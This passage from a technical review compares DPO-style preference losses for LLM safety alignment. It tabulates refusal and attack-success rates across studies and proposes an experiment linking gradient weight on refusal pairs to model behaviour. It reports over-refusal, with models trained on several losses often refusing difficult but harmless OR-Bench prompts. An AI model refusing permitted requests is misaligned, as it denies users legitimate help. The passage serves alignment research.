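| *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | Safe answers, AdvBench | DPO 78.3%, with POET 87.3% |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* | One model, ten languages | Successful attacks | DPO 8.4%, SimPO 11.1% |
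| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* | Prompts unlike the training data | Safety score | DPO 0.905, KTO 0.785, ORPO 0.731 |
| *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* | DPO towards refusals and safe answers | Successful attacks | 59.7% before, 3.0% after |
| *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* | Hausa refusals, supervised training then DPO | Refusals, harmful and harmless prompts | 100% and 11% |
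| *Similar Models Learn Differently* | DPO on Chatbot Arena | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Down 9.1 points |
| Menezes and colleagues | 1.72B Portuguese model, own pairs | Refusals of harmful prompts | 0 of 16 |

The rows use different models, prompts and judges, so only figures within a row are comparable. Across rows, plain DPO results range from almost complete refusal to no refusal. The data and the starting model probably matter more than modest changes to the loss.

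The order of the pairs can matter too. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, presented safety pairs in stages during DPO training. The rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar prompts fell by 13.6 percentage points, averaged over three model families with three seeds each, and over-refusal stayed near zero. A β-DPO experiment would have to control for order, because its rule compares each batch with earlier ones.

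Low over-refusal is not typical of models trained with these losses. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares its own DPO variant with DPO, IPO and three losses designed for noisy labels. Models trained with each of the six losses often refused the difficult but harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and the CompassDPO model refused more of them than the plain DPO model.

β-DPO and α-DPO are absent from all of these comparisons, and a safety test of either method may not exist.

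### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracks both the gradient weight on safety-relevant pairs and the model's behaviour in the same run. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) comes close. Its loss gives each pair a target probability q, and the update is proportional to σ(βΔ) − q, so training narrows the gap Δ once σ(βΔ) exceeds q. With q = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the refusal pair would reach its target at a gap of 22. The paper plots rewards and loss during training and reports toxicity and XSTest results, but it does not relate the weight on particular pairs to the model's answers to those prompts.

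An experiment comparing how these losses affect safety would start every run from the same model, one that often complies with harmful requests. Every run would also use the same dataset, with four kinds of pair: a refusal against a harmful answer, two refusals, a useful answer against an unnecessary refusal, and ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The runs would cover DPO at several values of β, DPO with an offset on every pair, β-DPO with and without its filter, and SimPO with and without γ. Supervised training on the refusals would be the baseline. Each loss would need its own learning rate and several seeds.

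At regular intervals, the developer would record four things for each refusal pair:

- the gradient weight, and its share of the total weight in the batch
- the log-probability of both responses, token by token
- how often the model complies when it answers the prompt freely
- how often it complies when the reply already contains a harmful opening

Recording only the preference margin would miss changes in a model's capabilities. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, one model's performance on logic tests briefly improved while its margin fell, and the paper advises developers to monitor capabilities as well as margins.

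These records would distinguish three kinds of failure. If the weight has collapsed while the model still complies, saturation is a plausible cause. If the weight is high and the refusal is losing probability, the update is in the wrong direction. A high weight with a refusal that is slowly gaining probability, as in the Manacá run, suggests that training stopped too soon.

A correlation would not establish the cause, because pairs that saturate early may differ in other ways. To test for causation, the developer could take a DPO checkpoint where the weight on many refusal pairs has fallen below a tenth of its starting value and the model still complies with those requests. The developer would then continue training three copies: one unchanged, a second with the factor on those pairs reset to 0.5, and a third with the same amount of extra weight given to randomly chosen pairs. If the second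 copy became safer than the third without refusing more harmless requests, saturation had been limiting the model's safety gains.

The test set would have to be much larger than 16 prompts. Detecting a fall in harmful answers from 10% to 5% with 80% power takes about 435 independent prompts per model. Detecting an equal change in over-refusal would take a similar number of harmless prompts.
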